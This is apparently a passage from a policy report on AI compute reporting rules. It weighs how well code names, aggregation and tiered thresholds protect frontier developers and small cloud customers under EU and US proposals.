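The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes almost the opposite approach from using code names. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission must publish a list of such models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*. The list would make the models' names public but leave the details with the regulator. The Act's confidentiality rules also cover the documents that developers of these models hand over, according to the chapter reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

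A model's place on the list would reveal little about its training run. It suggests that the run used more than 10^25 FLOP, which people already assume of the largest developers' models, though the Commission can also designate smaller models for other reasons. The timing of the listing could reveal more, because a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, which may be long before release. If the Commission listed the model right away, it would reveal an unreleased product. It could avoid this by waiting until the model is on the market.

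The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the list will contain only names or also dates and compute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to say even which model versions were available in the EU.

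### What a code name adds inside an agency

Even where the law protects the whole record, an agency has reasons to use codes instead of customers' names in its working copies. An economist who studies trends in compute doesn't need the names, and a slide or misdirected email does less damage if it shows "K-17" rather than "Halden AI." A curious employee can't find Halden's records by searching for its name. If the agency keeps the key in a separate system and logs every use, it can see who looked up which company, and a thief who copies only the working files has to do the matching described earlier to identify the companies.

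Matching a coded record to a frontier developer may take an afternoon, so the code slows a thief down without stopping them. It works best against accidents and idle curiosity, which are probably more common than espionage. Officials may come to treat coded files as anonymous and share them more freely than named ones. An agency could prevent this by giving coded frontier records the same security classification, access limits and penalties as named records.

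## Which customers these privacy designs protect

Code names don't hide frontier developers, because there are few such companies and the public knows a lot about each. Most other companies that rent chips to train AI models have hundreds of peers, and hardly anyone outside follows their computing. Pseudonymization and aggregation might therefore protect these smaller customers well, if the reports include them.

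### How many developers each threshold reaches

In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, about ten times as many as the 33 above 10^25. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many start-ups can afford. In April 2024, the same paper confirmed 81 models of this size and listed 86 more that might qualify. If both groups are counted, the total nearly doubled in 14 months. At that pace it would reach about 750 by December 2026, though part of the growth probably came from more thorough searching.

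These figures count models, but a code name hides a customer, so the table also estimates the number of developers. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each, and the table applies that ratio at lower thresholds. In the five-firm example, knowing the provider, chip type and quarter reduced the effective number of candidates from 5 to 1.55, a factor of about 3.2. The last column divides the developer counts by the same factor.

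| Threshold (FLOP) | Known models, mid-2025 | Developers | Bits needed to pick out one | Candidates left after the same details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 33 | 12 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | about 100 (interpolated) | about 40 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 10^23 | at least 324 | about 120 | 6.9 | 37 |
| 10^23, with unpublished runs | unknown | 300 (assumed) | 8.2 | 93 |

The estimates of 40 and 120 developers are probably too low, because a small company is less likely than Google to have trained several large models. They also leave out everyone who trains a model without telling the public. Rahman and colleagues note that cybersecurity companies and firms that sell to other businesses often reveal no technical details, and that some labs, though it's not known how many, may keep whole models secret. A cloud company's records would include these runs and failed ones, so a reporting rule with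 a threshold of 10^23 could plausibly cover 300 customers.

The candidate set also depends on the year of the run. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted ten models above 10^24 FLOP, from six companies. A coded record from that time would still have about six candidates today, however many developers have passed 10^24 FLOP since.

### Three hundred candidates instead of five

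If 300 customers are equally likely to be behind a record, a reader who uses the provider, chip type and quarter can narrow them to 93 equally likely candidates. A guess would then be right about 1 percent of the time, whereas the same details let the reader identify firm A with 90 percent confidence.

This calculation assumes that the details rule out the same share of candidates in both cases, but they could rule out a far larger share when there are 300 customers. If those customers were spread evenly over ten providers, four chip types and four quarters, each of the 160 combinations would have an average of fewer than two customers. Exact dates and a FLOP figure would make nearly every record unique. A small customer's record can therefore be as distinctive as K-17's, and it is harder to identify only because outsiders don't know which small customer used which provider and chips.

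K-58 is an invented biotech start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It needed 64 B200s for 40 days, which would cost about $320,000 at the price SpaceX charged Anthropic in June. Running 64 chips doesn't require a new building or a permit application. The accounting rule about customers who bring in 10 percent of revenue would apply to K-58 only if its provider earned less than about $3.2 million a year. K-58 is also thousands of times too small to be one of the five developers whose chip use Epoch AI estimates. Even when a model has been published, estimates of its training compute can be very rough. Epoch AI considers those it labels "speculative" accurate only to within a factor of 30.

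The German study of tax records supports the contrast, since it matched far fewer of the smallest firms than of the largest. It still matched about a third of the smallest because its commercial database covered small firms too. If someone built a similar database of start-ups and their cloud providers, code names would protect K-58 less well.

Code names also offer little protection against a reader who already knows the customer. A former employee who knows K-58's provider, chip type and quarter would find only one or two matching records in the example above, and could then learn the size of the run.

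Totals protect small customers better. If K-58's run were added to the four-customer total of 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it would make up about 0.02 percent of the sum. Any rounding would hide it, even though readers could still learn a lot about Halden from the same total.

### What smaller customers have to hide

K-58 may not want competitors to know it is training a model at all. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether some companies' AI products, such as Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, ran on the companies' own models or on OpenAI's. A compute record could settle that question. It could also embarrass a start-up that had told investors it was training a large model but whose record showed a much smaller run.

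A start-up's compute bill helps show how quickly it is spending its money. If K-58 had raised $4 million, this one run would have used 8 percent of it in 40 days. A rival who knew that could estimate when K-58 would need new investors, and a potential investor could use it to bargain for a lower price.

A customer's ownership can be sensitive too. The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to identify anyone who owned 25 percent or more of a foreign customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain companies, told the department that this information is often not public and is "highly commercially sensitive." The coalition expected foreign business customers to move to providers outside the United States rather than disclose their owners.

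Some customers want to keep their field of research secret. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The Commerce Department planned to cover these models in a separate survey, according to the Federal Register notice. K-58's name on a list of that survey's respondents would reveal that it was training a large biological model, even if the list contained no other information. That could interest competitors and anyone hoping to steal a model with dangerous uses.

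Foreign customers may worry most about the US government itself. A code name in a published file would not help them, because the department got their names from the January 2024 reporting form.

### Small customers who stand out

Some small customers are as easy to identify as K-17. The simplest case is a company that is the only one of its kind in its country. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues had confirmed by April 2024, 43 came from the United States, 19 from China, and six from the United Kingdom alone. All other single countries together accounted for only ten. DeepMind had developed all six British models, so a coded record of a British customer with a run above 10^23 FLOP would probably have been DeepMind's, even though the threshold was low and there were many candidates worldwide.

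Large AI computers are also concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing countries, now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputers. It also notes that a computer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely. So a record that shows only where the chips are protects a customer better than one that shows the customer's home country.

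An unusual chip can also reveal who a customer is. Most customers rent Nvidia chips, so the chip type does little to identify them. But a start-up that tries a new manufacturer's chip may be that manufacturer's only large customer, and the manufacturer has a strong incentive to name the start-up in a press release.

A sudden jump in use is a third kind of clue to a customer's identity. Suppose K-58's use rises thirtyfold just after a biotech start-up announces a large funding round. If the authority keeps the same code from quarter to quarter, a reader can compare the date of the jump with the news. Quarterly totals for a small region could show the same jump even without customer codes.

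An agency can check for these cases before it releases anything. For each record, it can count the other customers with the same country, chip type and approximate size, and remove details until the group is large enough. This works for most small customers because there are others to group them with. For K-17, the group would still be too small after the agency had removed every detail it could.

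### Are small customers in the reports at all?

Code names protect only the customers who appear in the reports. Heim and colleagues argue for rules that cover only the few customers who build frontier systems, partly to keep the compliance burden low. Under such rules, everyone else's main privacy protection is the high threshold, which keeps them out of the reports. The Commerce Department also expected its September 2024 rule for developers to cover at most 15 companies, all of which it described as "well-resourced technology companies."

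Such a threshold leaves out many developers but little of the compute. Kumar and Manning (2025) calculate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used 90 percent of the training compute in 2023. Their figures come from a database of notable models, which misses many small ones, so the true share was probably somewhat lower.

The objection is convincing for frontier reporting. Under a rule like the September 2024 proposal, code names would apply almost entirely to the firms they protect least. Code names would be more useful under a rule with a low threshold, such as the planned survey of biological models, or one that records every customer.

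The January 2024 cloud rule would have required providers to report large training runs and to maintain a program to identify their foreign customers, whatever those customers did, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the identification program would in practice cover American customers too, because a provider can't know who is foreign without checking everyone.

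According to the coalition's comment, the department's low estimate was 25 providers with 100 to 1,000 new accounts each, or 2,500 to 25,000 in total. The coalition thought there could be far more providers, because the definition was broad enough to cover most of the 17,000 businesses in the closest census category. It also warned that, until the department set a technical threshold for AI models, providers would need to report any AI work by a foreign customer, however small. In that case, the training reports would also have included many small customers.

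An identification program exists to record names, so code names could protect only the copies made for research or for other agencies. They would suit a file of 25,000 accounts, since picking out one account takes 14.6 bits of information. Providers would keep the original names and addresses, and the coalition noted that they would have to store this sensitive material for years after a customer had left.

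### Newcomers and secret programs

A firm that joins the largest developers may lose more privacy from a published count than the developers already there. If five firms have reported frontier training plans every quarter and the next count is six, readers learn that another firm plans to train at that scale but learn nothing new about the original five.

Readers may also be able to guess who the newcomer is. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 30 percent chance that one company was planning such a run, and a 5 percent chance for each of three others. If exactly one of the four has joined, the probability that it is the main suspect rises to 73 percent. The newcomer could be a start-up that had hoped to surprise its rivals, or a large company that had told shareholders it would not compete in frontier models.

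Early reporting makes this worse. The September 2024 proposal covered runs planned for the next six months, so the count could rise before the newcomer started training. The law firm Steptoe notes that the EU's notices can also come before training is complete because developers are expected to plan their compute in advance.

The US proposal would have hidden departures better than arrivals. A company that no longer had any activity to report would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters, so a count of all filers would have shown each new firm immediately but kept including a firm for almost two years after its reportable activity ended.

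An authority could publish the count of firms in ranges, such as "five to nine," so that a rise from five to six would not show. The published range would still reveal a newcomer when the count passed nine. Delaying the update until the new firm has released its model protects the firm better, but the public then learns about new frontier developers only from their products.

Secret state programs have a similar problem. Two of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed came from government institutions, and any secret ones would be missing from their list. If a foreign government rented chips through a front company, a code would hide the company's name from the public. But a sixth filer that matched no known developer would attract attention, and the agency that holds the name would investigate. That could expose the program, but know-your-customer rules exist partly to find such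 customers. A government could leave its own secret program out of the published count, an option that a start-up doesn't have.

### Who bears the costs

Reporting rules can take a larger share of a small firm's budget because much of the cost is the same for everyone. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favored stricter rules, estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, or 1.34 percent of the total investment. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent. The organization considered both shares negligible. Its estimate covered testing, documentation and quality management, all of which take more work than a compute report.

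The Commerce Department expected its developer rule to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if 15 had to report. That is a small burden for a frontier developer. The department concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because none had enough computing power to be covered.

Complaints about costs were much stronger over the cloud rule, which would have affected small providers directly. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up customer identification. The coalition also compared the department's estimate of $39 per customer check with a survey in which banks reported $500 to $4,500 per review. That comparison probably overstates the cost to cloud providers, because banks have to investigate where a client's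 money comes from. SIIA, a software industry association, also raised concerns about higher costs and privacy, "particularly for small and medium-sized businesses."

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argued that open-source AI projects often have many informal contributors and no clear owner, so there may be no one able to report who possesses the model or how it is secured. The center, part of a technology policy think tank, asked the bureau to adjust its requirements for such projects.

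Privacy designs don't reduce any of these costs. A small provider has to collect and check a customer's name before anyone can replace it with a code, and then it has to protect the key that links the two. Cost is therefore a strong objection to identifying every cloud customer but a weak one to reporting a few frontier runs.

### Weak protection can be worth having

Defenders of code names can accept all this and still want them for the largest developers, because codes cost almost nothing. Suppose a leak of Halden's records would cost the company $100 million and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $5 million a year, and a code that reduced it by 1 percent would be worth $50,000 a year. Assigning codes by software and storing the key separately could cost less than that.

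The argument is sound for the code itself, but not for removing the provider or the size of the run, since the authority needs both. It also fails if legislators accept codes as a substitute for stronger measures. A law with code names but no penalty for leaks would leave Halden worse off than one with real names and penalties.

### One rule or two

A single rule for all customers would be simpler, but the larger group would not hide frontier developers. K-17's run was 1,750 times as large as K-58's, so a reader could pick out K-17 from 300 small customers by sorting the file by FLOP and looking only at the top.

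Several groups have asked for rules that vary with size or risk, for different reasons. Heim and colleagues would limit oversight to frontier customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition criticized the cloud rule's "one-size-fits-all approach" to providers and resellers, and wanted standards to reflect how much computing power a service offers. The Future Society supported tiered rules too, but wanted stricter binding requirements from 10^24 FLOP upward.

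The EU already sorts developers into tiers. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat models above 10^23 FLOP that generate language, images or video as general-purpose models, while the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes subject to the rules only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that businesses making small changes "should not be unduly burdened."

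The Center for Data Innovation argues that reporting should depend on a model's performance rather than on training compute, because a model trained with less compute can be more capable, and more dangerous, than a larger one. Under such a rule, some small developers would have to report, and their presence in the file would reveal that they had built an unusually capable model. There would be few of them and many people would be interested in them, so a code name would protect them about as badly as it protects K-17.

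If compute remains the dividing line, separate privacy rules could look like this:

| | Smaller customers | Frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | replaced by a code, with the key kept by the provider | known to the agency, with codes in working copies |
| FLOP figure | a broad range | exact |
| Main protection | codes and large totals | limited access and penalties for disclosure |
| Published figures | totals and counts | counts in ranges, after a delay |

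This would give K-58 protection that works for it, without making Halden rely on protection that fails in its case. Small customers who stand out, such as the only one in a country, would need the stricter treatment in the right-hand column. The agency would also have to watch for customers who split a run to stay in the left-hand column.

The hardest choice is where to put the boundary. Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. If the boundary stayed at 10^25, the frontier group would gradually fill with ordinary companies. If it were instead one-tenth of the largest run so far, they expect 14 to 16 new models above it each year, which would come from seven or eight developers if each trained two.

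A moving boundary limits the strict rules to the firms that need them, but it can also reveal confidential information. If an agency calculated the boundary from confidential reports, announcing that it had risen to 8 × 10^25 FLOP would reveal that some developer had just completed a run of 8 × 10^26. The agency could avoid this by using only public estimates, or by raising the boundary in large steps on dates fixed in advance.
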